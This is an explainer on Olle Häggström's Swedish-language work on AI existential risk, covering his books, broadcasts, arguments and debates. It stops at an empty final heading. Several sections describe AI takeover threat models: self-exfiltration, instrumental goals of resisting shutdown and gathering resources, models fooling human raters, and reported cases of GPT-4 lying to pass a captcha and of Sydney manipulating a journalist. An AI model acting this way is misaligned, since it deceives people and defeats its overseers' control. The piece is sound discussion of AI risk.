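# Olle Häggström's Swedish-language lectures and debates on AI existential risk

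## Who is Olle Häggström, and where has he spoken about AI risk in Swedish?

Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. For more than a decade he has warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. He has made this case to international readers in English and to the Swedish public in Swedish, through lectures, radio, podcasts, newspaper articles and a book, *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines").

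### From probability theory to AI

Most of Häggström's research is in probability theory. His Chalmers University of Technology profile, *Olle Häggström*, lists 164 publications, many of them on percolation, the study of when links that open or close at random join up into long connected paths. The list also includes Swedish articles on climate science, pseudoscience and religion in schools. In Cast IT's English-language interview *Technology and the Future of Humanity*, the hosts introduce him as a leading Swedish public intellectual. He belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and has written five books, according to a Meetup notice for one of his talks.

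Häggström was writing about AI in Swedish by 2014, when the popular science magazine *Forskning & Framsteg* published his article *Vad händer när datorerna blir smartare än vi?* ("What Happens When Computers Become Smarter Than We Are?") (Häggström, 2014). Three years later he organised a two-month guest research programme, *Existential Risk to Humanity*, at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. The futurist Anders Sandberg was its invited guest professor, and about a dozen other researchers came for a public workshop in September 2017.

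Häggström later wrote in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that the issue had long seemed somewhat abstract to him, because he believed the crucial transition was most likely decades away. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours from the rules alone and then beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Häggström (2017), who has followed chess closely for decades, wrote in *Do not obey in advance* and the blog posts archived with it that the result made him consider revising his view of how fast AI was moving, though he allowed that his attachment to chess might be making him overreact. His expected timelines began to shrink in earnest around 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, and concluded that he had to take seriously the possibility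 that the transition was only years away. In the Swedish recordings from before 2019, he is therefore describing a danger that he thought was probably decades away.

### The terms he uses

An existential risk (*existentiell risk*) is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across all relevant cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across those abilities. A large language model (*stor språkmodell*), such as the models that power ChatGPT, is AI trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a text or answer a question by making that prediction repeatedly.

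AI alignment is the work of giving powerful AI systems goals and values compatible with human welfare. Swedish has no settled word for it, and Häggström uses the English one. In a March 2023 opinion article for the technology magazine *Ny Teknik*, he described the task as ensuring that the first AGI machines have values in line with ours. Two years later, in the Lund lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI Is Humanity's Most Fateful Question"), Häggström (2025) spoke instead of the first really powerful AI systems. The change fits his complaint in the same lecture that people, himself included, had overused the term AGI. The term suggests that AI must manage everything a human can before it matters, which makes it tempting to dismiss AI whenever a system fails at some simple task.

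### The two books

Oxford University Press published Häggström's English-language book *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity* in 2016. In it he questions the assumption that scientific and technical progress is automatically good, and AI is one of many hazards he covers. In a Swedish review, also titled *Here Be Dragons*, in the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) divided the dangers into those that could strike whatever people do, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and those that depend on human choices, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens, cheap weapons from nanotechnology and an AI breakthrough. Bergström took the book's main message to be that humanity needs much more research on such risks. Häggström also discusses whether it is wise to send messages to possible alien civilisations, and how much weight people today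 should give to the welfare of people in the far future.

Bergström found the book well written and thought-provoking, but several points in the AI argument did not persuade him. He doubted that a program could find really new means to an end, since it only carries out its programmer's instructions. He also doubted that a superintelligence would be beyond control. Häggström had argued that such a machine could use threats to stop people from pulling the plug. Bergström replied that the threats become empty once the plug is out, and that a prisoner can be far more intelligent than the guard. The reply about the plug works only if the machine cannot arrange for the punishment to be carried out after it is switched off. AlphaZero has since weakened his doubt about new means. Its programmers gave it the rules and a way of learning, and it worked out its own strategy, rediscovering many of the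 traditional openings.

A sceptic blogger was harsher in *Harbingers of Doom*, a multi-part review on Debunking Denialism. The blogger praised Häggström's account of infinite sets and Alan Turing's theory of computation as exceedingly clear, but attacked nearly everything in the chapter about future AI. The blogger accused Häggström of inconsistency about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, because he calls such trends mere curve-fitting but later counts them as evidence that the study of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves itself) is scientific. The blogger also objected that researchers had predicted human-level AI for some sixty years and had been wrong every time. In 2016 that record was a fair reason for caution about dates, but it could not show that the next prediction would fail. The blogger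 conceded in the comments that this instalment would be by far the weakest of the series, because it covered subjects the blogger knew less well.

Häggström has since said that parts of the book have aged reasonably well, but that the chapter on AI is "very much out of date". He refers readers instead to an English text from February 2025, *Our AI Future and the Need to Stop the Bear*.

The Stockholm publisher Fri Tanke published Häggström's *Tänkande maskiner: Den artificiella intelligensens genombrott* ("Thinking Machines: The Breakthrough of Artificial Intelligence") in the spring of 2021. The book is entirely about AI and covers the technical advances of the 2010s, automation and the labour market, catastrophic scenarios, the race between developers, and tentative ideas for preventing the worst. In a short blog post titled *Thinking machines*, Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software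 engineering in Gothenburg, recommended it as summer reading and called it popular in style but solid in its examples and research. He presents the book as the work of a fellow professor, so the post is more a friendly notice than a critical review.

The book needed an update within two years, so Häggström wrote a long extra chapter for the new edition, finishing it in September 2023. The publisher, Fri Tanke, has put the chapter online for free as *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("The Course of Events 2021–2023"). If one has to date the start of a new era in AI, Häggström proposes 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. But he describes ChatGPT as a convenient interface to an existing model, GPT-3.5. Earlier users had to write the beginning of a sentence and hope that the model would complete it well, whereas ChatGPT let them simply ask. He considers GPT-4, released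 in March 2023, the larger technical step.

The chapter also explains plainly how such models came about. Older language models chose the next word based on the previous word or a fixed number of previous words. The transformer, a design from a research group at Google, lets a model use the parts of the preceding text that seem most relevant. OpenAI then tested how much the design would improve with more computing power and more text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. To show what GPT-4 could do, Häggström reprints an example from researchers at Microsoft, who asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The rhyme makes it unlikely that the model copied word for word one of the many versions of Euclid's proof in its training data. Häggström notes that people dispute whether the result counts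 as understanding.

He also corrects himself in the chapter. He writes that in 2021 he was still influenced by the old idea that machines would take over manual work first and intellectual or artistic work much later. By 2023 he thought a plumber or a carpenter was probably safer from the coming upheaval than a lawyer or a copywriter. He was also much more inclined to believe that the existing method, large neural networks with ever more data and computing power, could lead to AI that continues technological development without human help.

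### Two blogs, two languages

Häggström has blogged since 2011 at *Häggström hävdar* (roughly "Häggström Maintains"). He writes in both Swedish and English, so he might announce a radio appearance in Swedish and then argue against an American critic in English. The blog is the closest thing to a catalogue of his Swedish lectures and broadcasts, since he tends to post a notice, a link and sometimes a frank opinion of how they went. Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, wrote that several of his overview lectures on AI were available there on video and that they had varied in quality.

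He started his newer English newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, to reach new audiences. He reasoned that getting AI right will take global coordination, which requires people in many countries to know what is at stake. He planned to make it his main outlet for writing about the AI-driven upheaval he expects over the next five or ten years, and to keep *Häggström hävdar* for lesser issues, some mostly of interest to Swedes. Readers who follow only his Swedish writing will therefore miss much of what he now writes about AI.

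### The Swedish record

The 2017 guest programme brought Häggström his first concentrated period of Swedish publicity on AI risk. That July, he had already discussed Elon Musk's warnings about AI with the AI researcher Fredrik Heintz on *Studio Ett*, a current affairs programme on the national radio channel P1. Häggström found the discussion unstructured and complained that Heintz ended it by reducing a question about all of humanity to whether Sweden was keeping up. Newspaper and radio interviews about the guest programme followed in September.

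In November the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett spoke at a seminar in Stockholm on consciousness and thinking machines, to an audience of about 800. Häggström attended, hoping someone would press Dennett to justify his lack of concern about superintelligence. The next day he recorded a podcast about the seminar with its organiser, Christer Sturmark, head of Fri Tanke.

He returned to the publisher's podcast, *Fri Tanke-podden*, in May 2021 and appeared on *Om filosofers liv och tankar* ("On the Lives and Thoughts of Philosophers") the following month. His appearances became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI and the Manhattan project* and neighbouring posts, Häggström (2023) reported three long podcast interviews in little more than a month, two in Swedish and one in English, all on programmes that had invited him before. In the same weeks he argued about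 OpenAI in the daily *Göteborgs-Posten* and opened a half-day seminar at Chalmers on AI and the future of higher education. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt spoke after him, and the speakers finished with a panel discussion.

In order of date, the main Swedish-language items are these:

| Date | Item | Format, host and partner | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2017 | *Studio Ett*, on Musk's warnings | Radio, P1, with Fredrik Heintz | Swedish Radio, about 1 hour 19 minutes into the programme |
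| 3 September 2017 | Interview on existential threats | Newspaper, *Dagens Nyheter*, with Anders Sandberg | The paper's website, behind a paywall |
| 20 September 2017 | *Vetandets värld* ("The World of Knowledge"), on the guest programme | Radio report of 20 minutes, P1, with several of the guest researchers | Swedish Radio |
| 21 September 2017 | Morning conversation | Local radio, P4 Göteborg, with host Stefan Livh and Anders Sandberg | Swedish Radio, from about 1 hour 34 minutes |
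| December 2017 | *Fri Tanke-podden* | Podcast, with Christer Sturmark | *Häggström hävdar*, 7 December 2017 |
| May 2021 | *Fri Tanke-podden* | Podcast, Fri Tanke | The podcast's archive |
| June 2021 | *Om filosofers liv och tankar* | Podcast | The podcast's archive |
| February–March 2023 | New episodes of both podcasts | Long interviews on GPT and other AI | *Häggström hävdar*, 25 March 2023 |
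| 2 March 2023 | *AI före och efter 2022* ("AI Before and After 2022") | Lecture, Chalmers AI Research Centre (CHAIR) | CHAIR's YouTube channel |
| 13 May 2025 | *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* | Lecture, Rausing symposium, Lund | Full Swedish text on his Chalmers web pages |

Häggström gave other talks to Swedish audiences under English titles, so it is unclear which language he spoke. In *Existentiell risk i Stockholm* ("Existential Risk in Stockholm"), Häggström (2018) announced a lecture at Stockholm University for the Swedish effective altruism association, a group that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers' summary grouped machine intelligence with biotechnology and nanotechnology, much as the 2016 book had done, and likened prevailing attitudes to research to "running blindfolded at full speed through a minefield". In May 2023 he gave a seminar at Linköping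 University, *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (Linköping University, 2023). The following month the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he is an affiliated researcher, posted a recording of his seminar *Large Language Models, AI Risk and AI Alignment* (Häggström, 2023).

The Swedish Research Council (2024) has a recording of its October conference on AI and research ethics, where Häggström shared a session with speakers from the Swedish Defence University and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. On 30 March 2026, he gave a talk for a broad audience on the Chalmers campus about Alan Turing's life and ideas on thinking machines (University of Gothenburg, *Alan Turing and modern-day AI*, 2026). Chalmers has announced a public conversation between Häggström and Anders Ådahl for September 2026.

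## What argument do his lectures make?

Häggström's fullest recent statement of his case in Swedish is his May 2025 Lund lecture. He said he had come to see the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent of the questions that will decide humanity's future, ahead of climate change. He argued that people could lose control of the future by handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, or because AI starts improving itself so quickly that it leaves humans behind.

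The steps in the argument have very different kinds of support:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and a doctor's involvement can make the result worse | Data, from narrow studies |
| Human participation will stop helping in other fields, as it did in chess | Analogy |
| Competition will push people out of decisions | Judgement |
| AI manages longer and longer software tasks | Data up to March 2025, extrapolation after that |
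| AI will take over AI research and soon become superintelligent | Judgement, informed by models and scenarios |
| A more capable "species" could displace humans | Analogy |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably be a catastrophe | Judgement, backed by a theory of goals |

### When human help stops helping

Häggström began with two studies in *Nature* in which an AI system outperformed doctors at diagnosis. The studies covered only diagnosis through a text interface, and he said it was far too early to claim that AI had overtaken the profession. More important for his argument, doctors in one of the studies who had access to the system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone.

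That result is a problem for the ideal of keeping a "human in the loop", in which AI assists people and people have the last word. Supporters of the ideal often cite cases where a human and an AI together do better than the AI alone, and their favourite example is chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's program Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he launched centaur chess, in which human players may consult a chess program before they move. The game stayed interesting as long as the human added something. By the late 2010s, an opponent who always played the computer's recommendations was almost impossible to beat, and interest collapsed.

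Häggström guesses that society will keep insisting on human doctors for as long as it can, even if medicine reaches the same point. He does not envy those doctors, who would be formally responsible for decisions they might not understand and would not dare to change, because their changes would make things worse.

Chess is an easy case for a machine because the rules never change and every game has a clear result. Diagnosis from a written description resembles chess more than other parts of a doctor's work do, such as examining a patient or weighing a risky treatment against the patient's wishes. The history of centaur chess therefore shows that a human contribution can shrink to nothing, but not how soon that might happen in other professions.

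Häggström nevertheless thinks that almost every sector of society may be heading the same way. Demands for efficiency lead more and more organisations to remove people from decision-making, and companies that refuse on principle lose out to their competitors. If this process runs to its end, humans will no longer take part in governing society or be able to influence the future. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment (*gradvis förlust av makt*). It can happen without any machine rebelling or any single machine being superintelligent.

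He offered no measurements to support this step, which depends on his judgement that competition will overcome laws, professional rules and habit. His own guess about doctors suggests that it may not always do so. Still, a doctor who signs whatever the system proposes has formal authority but isn't making the decision, so a law requiring human approval would not by itself remove his worry.

### Longer and longer software tasks

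The best numerical evidence in the lecture concerns programming. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety, published a study of how long a task AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and its main figure is the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average.

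If the trend continues, the task length *t* months after March 2025 will be 2^(t/7) hours. It will reach eight hours, a full working day, after three doublings in December 2026, and about 35 hours, most of a working week, in March 2028. The formula also fits the past reasonably well. It gives a task length of about three and a half seconds for May 2019, ten doublings before March 2025.

So far the extrapolation has held up, and progress may have been faster. In December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Häggström had said in Lund that improvement since 2024 seemed faster than the long-term trend. A small difference in pace changes the extrapolation a great deal. With a doubling time of five months instead of seven, it would give about 18 hours for December 2026.

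He also warned his audience that such curve-fitting (*kurvanpassning*) involves large uncertainties, the same reservation he had once expressed about Moore's law. A model that can complete a long, well-defined programming task may still be poor at deciding which task is worth doing, which is a large part of research.

### AI that does AI research

Software matters so much to Häggström because AI is itself software. A system that is good enough at programming and research can help build its successor, which can then help build the next one. He took a detailed version of this idea from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. He called it the most ambitious and best work yet on how AI might develop over the coming years.

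In the scenario, AI becomes as good at developing AI as the best human researchers in 2027. The leading companies can then put hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work, and within a few months they have superintelligence. The story splits at the end of 2027. One branch ends with human extinction as early as 2030, while the other goes considerably better.

The decisive year has not yet begun, so nobody can say whether the central forecast was right. Developments so far have moved in the predicted direction. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though it has not replaced the human researchers. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, his translation of an essay he wrote for the Swedish magazine *Opulens*, Häggström (2026) reported, without giving a specific year, that Kokotajlo and another former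 OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, think AI may be only "a few short years" from taking over as the leading AI developer.

Häggström had already described the mechanism in the 2023 chapter that Fri Tanke put online, relying on a report by Tom Davidson, a risk analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson modelled several feedback effects together. Progress in AI attracts investment, which pays for more progress. AI tools also speed up AI research, and a company can copy these tools, which it cannot do with its staff. Davidson's model pointed to a dramatic acceleration.

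The speed of the takeoff would depend on what limits research. A million digital researchers would have to share the same computers, and if they spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the "few months" in *AI 2027* could become years. Häggström's conclusion does not depend on the shortest timeline, but a slower takeoff would give people more time to notice trouble and react.

In Lund, Häggström compared the arrival of superintelligence to the creation of a new species that pushes humans to second place. The comparison builds on the opening point of his *Ny Teknik* article (Häggström, 2023), that humans came to dominate the planet over the past 100,000 years almost entirely through intelligence, not muscle or stamina. In the *Opulens* essay, he extended the comparison by asking readers to consider how people treat pigs and chickens in factory farms.

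This is a good reason not to assume that the weaker species will be fine. It is less informative about what a superintelligence would do, because people choose how to train AI, while pigs had no part in designing humans. The outcome therefore depends on how well people can shape the AI's goals.

### Turing, Wiener and Yudkowsky

Häggström used three earlier thinkers to show that the worry is much older than ChatGPT. In 1951 Turing thought that if people built machines that could think much as humans do, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. Häggström quoted Turing in the original English in a November 2023 webinar for Informatics Europe's ethics working group. In Lund he presented Turing's argument as a forerunner of the idea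 that machines will improve themselves without human help. That reading is slightly generous, since machines that learn from conversation need not be able to redesign themselves.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener added the problem of giving a machine the right purpose. He wrote that if people use a machine so powerful that they cannot switch it off once they have started it, they need to be sure that the purpose they built into it is the one they really want, and not a colourful imitation. Häggström thinks this sentence could serve as a mission statement for AI alignment, a field that emerged decades later.

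Häggström credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with founding that field almost single-handedly in the 2000s. In 2008, Yudkowsky described what happens by default if people fail at it: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

These quotations give the argument a history and some memorable wording, but they are not evidence that it is correct, because Turing and Wiener were reasoning about machines that did not exist. Häggström also complains that AI researchers spent the half-century after Turing's warning building as boldly as they could, with hardly a thought for the risks. That historical claim is easier to support.

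### Final and instrumental goals

Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is easier to understand with the theory that Häggström explains in chapter 6 of *Tänkande maskiner*. He attributes the theory to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a final goal is something a machine pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with the final one.

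Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because either would lead to fewer paper clips. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and raw materials, which would help it make more. None of this comes from malice or a fear of death. Häggström calls the possible outcome *gemapokalyps*, "paperclip apocalypse".

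A machine whose goal was to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, rather than make paper clips, would also benefit from staying switched on and acquiring more computers. The idea that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones is called instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is the related idea that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A machine would not give up the goal of making paper clips just because it was intelligent enough to see that people found it silly.

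In the 2023 chapter, Häggström applied the theory to what Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called self-exfiltration, in which an AI escapes by copying itself to a server that its owner does not control. Whatever its final goal is, an AI can probably pursue it better if nobody can interfere. Once it has escaped, it can make further copies, and people would have to find every copy to undo the damage. This also answers Bergström's point that a machine's threats become empty once someone has pulled the plug, because there may be no single plug to pull.

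Companies normally train a model, test whether it is dangerous, and then release it. Häggström pointed out that a model capable of escaping could do so before the tests.

He has considered objections to the theory, including one from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued that it relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They said that in the prediction that AI will surpass humans, the word means a general ability that includes reflecting on one's goals, but in the claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal, it means only skill at reaching given goals. Häggström (2021) defended the standard argument against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a machine that reflects on its goals must judge them by some standard, and the standard it already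 has may be the number of paper clips.

The doubt Häggström has published about his own argument concerns moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. If they do, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover and act on them, which would solve the alignment problem. Häggström calls this the best candidate he can imagine for an unknown phenomenon that would save humanity without any human effort, but he considers it unlikely. The machine would have to care about the truths as well as know them. In the *Opulens* essay he stressed that an AI can have a deep knowledge of human values without sharing them.

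The theory describes what to fear if alignment fails, but not how likely it is to fail. To address that, Häggström borrows a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem (a question in computer science that by then remained unsolved after half a century of serious attempts), to impossible. Häggström puts alignment around the middle or closer to impossible, and admits that he cannot know. One reason for his pessimism is that companies train their models partly by having people rate the answers. If an AI can fool the raters, they cannot tell whether they are teaching it to follow the rules or to break them unnoticed.

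Häggström has also used a thought experiment about Lex Luthor, the Superman villain, which caused a quarrel with Mathias Sundin, a Swedish entrepreneur and former member of parliament. In March 2024 the magazine *Quillette* published Sundin's article *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), under the line that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, replied that Sundin continued to "grossly misrepresent the point" of the Lex Luthor example, although the two had discussed it in a long and tedious email exchange the previous December. He was tired of the dispute and refused to go into it again, so his reply neither describes the thought experiment nor corrects Sundin's reading. The line above Sundin's article is true of any thought experiment. A story about a villain or a paperclip machine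 can show that a danger makes sense, but estimating its probability requires other evidence.

### Why an AI would not need robots

Häggström thinks an AI takeover in the near future would probably not look like the uprising of armed robots that many people picture, because robotics lags far behind language models. But a system that can only write could still act in the physical world by persuading, paying or threatening people, or by manipulating them so subtly that they do not notice.

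His 2023 chapter contains several early examples. In 2022 Google's model LaMDA convinced one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, that it was conscious and suffering, and Lemoine put it in touch with a lawyer. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model had to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It offered a person money to help, and when the person jokingly asked whether they were talking to a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired.

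Häggström called these cases mostly isolated and harmless. Roose stayed married, and the tester had deliberately set up the captcha situation. The cases show that a model can sometimes influence or deceive one person, which is far less than manipulating a society. He worries that there may be a threshold above which models can do it systematically, and that nobody knows where it is.

The handover could also be slow and voluntary. Häggström compares it to *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* ("The Tale of the Big Computer"), a 1966 novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, in which an increasingly passive population lets the machines take over. This version of his takeover scenario resembles the gradual disempowerment he described in Lund.

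In the lecture he argued more generally that language should be taken seriously because people in modern societies exercise a great deal of their power through words, such as laws, orders, contracts and votes. He thought skill at software might matter even more, since an AI that can develop better AI can acquire whatever other skills it lacks. He did not believe an AI would need skills such as tying a shoelace before it could take over the world.

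### Why he stopped waiting for AGI

The shoelace example also helps explain his dissatisfaction with the term AGI. In the first edition of *Tänkande maskiner*, he used AGI as the milestone to watch for and contrasted it with narrow AI, which can handle only one limited kind of task. By 2023 he no longer thought the division worked, because GPT-4 had too many weaknesses to count as AGI but was too broadly capable to be called narrow.

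His other complaint is that the term tempts people to dismiss AI after any simple failure. One of his favourite examples is an automatic television camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed the linesman's bald head instead. Following a ball is not much use for seizing power. Humans and AI have very different strengths, so Häggström asks when AI will be far enough ahead of people in enough of the skills that matter for taking control. That could happen while AI still fails at things any child can do.

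In the 2023 chapter he preferred the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition avoids the checklist of human abilities, but one can hardly confirm such a change until it is well under way. His own question about the skills needed for a takeover is more useful as a warning, but much harder to turn into a test.

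His timelines have shortened along with this change of milestone. In 2021 he wrote that AGI might take a century or more, or only a few decades, and that it would be unwise to dismiss the OpenAI employees whose median estimate the year before had been 15 years. By September 2023 he thought the decisive moment might well come in the 2020s, though he still found it entirely reasonable to expect it in the 2030s, 2040s or later. In Lund he said that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, but that people should take seriously the increasingly common view in San Francisco and Silicon Valley that it was years away, not decades.

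Much of the evidence for these shifts is that other people changed their minds. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, once thought the breakthrough was distant because the brain has so much computing capacity, but came to believe that the new algorithms were more efficient than the brain's. Häggström noticed that people closer to the centre of events in California expected the breakthrough sooner. They may know more than outsiders, but people who believe superintelligence is imminent are also more likely to take jobs building it.

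Häggström acknowledged this problem in the 2023 chapter, where he wrote that following shifts in opinion, even among experts, was not a satisfactory way to make forecasts, and that he preferred written arguments that others could examine. He also warned that Cotra and Davidson were close colleagues and might share some groupthink, though he did not think this was enough to dismiss them. The title of his later talk to the group Stockholm AI Safety, *The fog is thick, the precipice may be near, and we are ill-prepared*, allowed for both the danger and the uncertainty.

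## How does he answer those who say AI cannot think or take over?

In April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Mathias Sundin wrote in the daily *Aftonbladet* that the model could not think and was not intelligent, "not even a little" (*inte ens lite*). He and Häggström were arguing about an open letter, signed by Häggström, that called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Häggström's reply had mostly outlined the theory behind his fear of a catastrophe. Sundin answered that the risks were pure speculation and a fantasy with no basis in fact.

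In *Are large language models intelligent?* and a neighbouring blog post, Häggström (2023) complained that Sundin had not engaged with the theory at all. He compared Sundin's dismissal of a whole research field, without knowing the subject, to the behaviour of climate deniers and creationists. He calls such dismissals AI risk denial (*AI-riskförnekeri*).

In a Twitter discussion after the exchange, Sundin put the risk of AGI destroying humanity at 0%, arguing that humanity would prevent it. Häggström replied that he hoped so too, but that people would have to take the risk seriously to prevent it. Sundin's estimate therefore relied on people averting a danger, which fits poorly with his claim that the danger is a fantasy.

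### A test for arguments against machine intelligence

In the 2023 chapter that Fri Tanke put online, Häggström asks readers to imagine that they doubt he has any intelligence and test him with a riddle. Michael is at a world-famous museum in France, looking at its best-known painting, but the artist only makes him think of his favourite cartoon character from childhood. Which country does the object in the character's hand come from? Häggström answers that the painting is the *Mona Lisa*, that Leonardo is also the name of one of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and that this turtle carries a katana, a sword from Japan.

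Google's language model PaLM gave this answer in the spring of 2022. Most readers who didn't know this would accept the answer as a sign of thought. Häggström argues that anyone who would credit him, but not PaLM, with reasoning for the same words needs a principled reason for treating them differently.

He then proposes a test for such reasons. When someone argues that AI cannot be intelligent, one should check whether a similar argument would show that humans cannot be intelligent either. If it would, one must either accept that absurd conclusion or reject the argument. Häggström applies the test to seven common arguments:

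1. Language models sometimes give foolish answers, so they lack common sense.
2. They can only repeat facts from their training.
3. They are only mathematics.
4. They only predict the next word.
5. Their words have no connection to things in the world.
6. They cannot be creative.
7. They are not conscious.

### Foolish mistakes

The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas relied entirely on the first argument in his 2023 report *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, a 50-page catalogue of the model's mistakes. GPT-4 gave the product of 1405 and 1421 as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. Arkoudas also told it that Mable had a pulse of 75 at nine in the morning and a blood pressure of 120/80 at seven in the evening, and that she died at eleven that night. When he asked whether she was alive at noon, it failed to answer correctly.

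In his chapter for Fri Tanke, Häggström replies that if a foolish remark proved that the speaker could not reason, no human who has learned to talk could reason. He also considers a more generous reading of the objection, that GPT-4 is less intelligent than people because it makes such mistakes more often. That would be a difference of degree, which could not show that GPT-4 has no intelligence.

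The comparison also depends on the choice of questions. Arkoudas defended his choice by saying that if a person made these mistakes, he would conclude without hesitation that the person could not reason. Häggström objects that Arkoudas chose tasks that are very easy for people and hard for GPT-4. A being with GPT-4's talents could choose tasks that are very easy for it and hard for people, and conclude that people cannot reason.

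In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this mixture of superhuman ability in some areas and subhuman ability in others "strange intelligence". In people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who cannot work out that Mable was alive at noon will probably struggle with most other reasoning. Arkoudas's rule is therefore reasonable for judging people, but it fails for a machine whose abilities are so uneven. The same unevenness weakens the argument Häggström bases on his riddle. A person who can get from the *Mona Lisa* to Japan can surely do much else, but PaLM's correct answer is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

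### "Only mathematics" and "only the next word"

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the third argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics, code and computers, not a living being, and that it is superstition to think it might one day decide to kill people. According to Häggström, this tacitly assumes that something built from simple, unintelligent parts cannot be intelligent. He counters that human brains are intelligent even though they consist of atoms, none of which is intelligent.

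The premise dates back at least to 1714, when the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He wrote that the visitor would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing that could explain a perception.

Some people say that the networks do "only matrix multiplication", which Häggström points out is not even accurate. Each layer of a neural network calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's values, which is a matrix multiplication, but then passes the results through a nonlinear function. Without that function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying *x* by a matrix *A* and then by a matrix *B* is the same as multiplying it once by the matrix *BA*.

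In his Lund lecture, Häggström used the name *reductio ad reductem* for the mistake of observing that a whole consists of simple parts and concluding that the whole does not exist. His example was Albert Einstein, whose brain consisted of atoms and elementary particles, each completely stupid. By this reasoning, Einstein could not have been intelligent. Everyone agrees that he was, so the reasoning must be wrong. Knowing that several people in the hall believed that today's AI has no intelligence, Häggström asked anyone who had never said anything stupid or failed at something easy to raise a hand.

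In Lund, Häggström put the claim that language models only predict the next word under the same heading, but he answers it more specifically in his chapter for Fri Tanke. He argues that people who make this claim confuse what developers train a model to do with what the model then does. Evolution "trained" humans to have as many fertile offspring as possible, yet humans use contraceptives. If GPT-4 explains why people should wear seat belts, dismissing the advice as mere word prediction is as mistaken as telling a driving instructor who says the same thing that he is only trying to reproduce. Häggström admits that he could have made this mistake himself a couple of years earlier.

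The reply also matters for his argument about risk, because it implies that training for one goal can produce other goals that nobody intended. It does not show that this has happened in any particular model. Häggström writes that people know very little about the drives a model may acquire in training, because even its developers do not properly understand what goes on inside the network. That is a reason to doubt confident claims either way about whether a model has goals of its own.

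Häggström answers the other arguments in the same way. People, too, know most facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, only because they heard or read them. The argument about creativity goes back to Ada Lovelace, a nineteenth-century computing pioneer, who thought all credit for a machine's work belonged to its programmer. Turing answered that people's genes, upbringing and education would then deserve the credit for whatever people create. On consciousness, Häggström says that intelligence is about what someone can do, whereas consciousness is about what it feels like, if anything, to be them.

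Häggström is less convincing on how words connect to things. He argues that people have no direct contact with a chair either, because light, sound and nerve signals carry information about it to the brain, much as text carries it to a language model. But a person can also sit on the chair, or tip it over and see what happens. A model that learns from text alone has only what people chose to write down. This may not rule out intelligence, but it is a larger difference than he allows.

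### How much the test can prove

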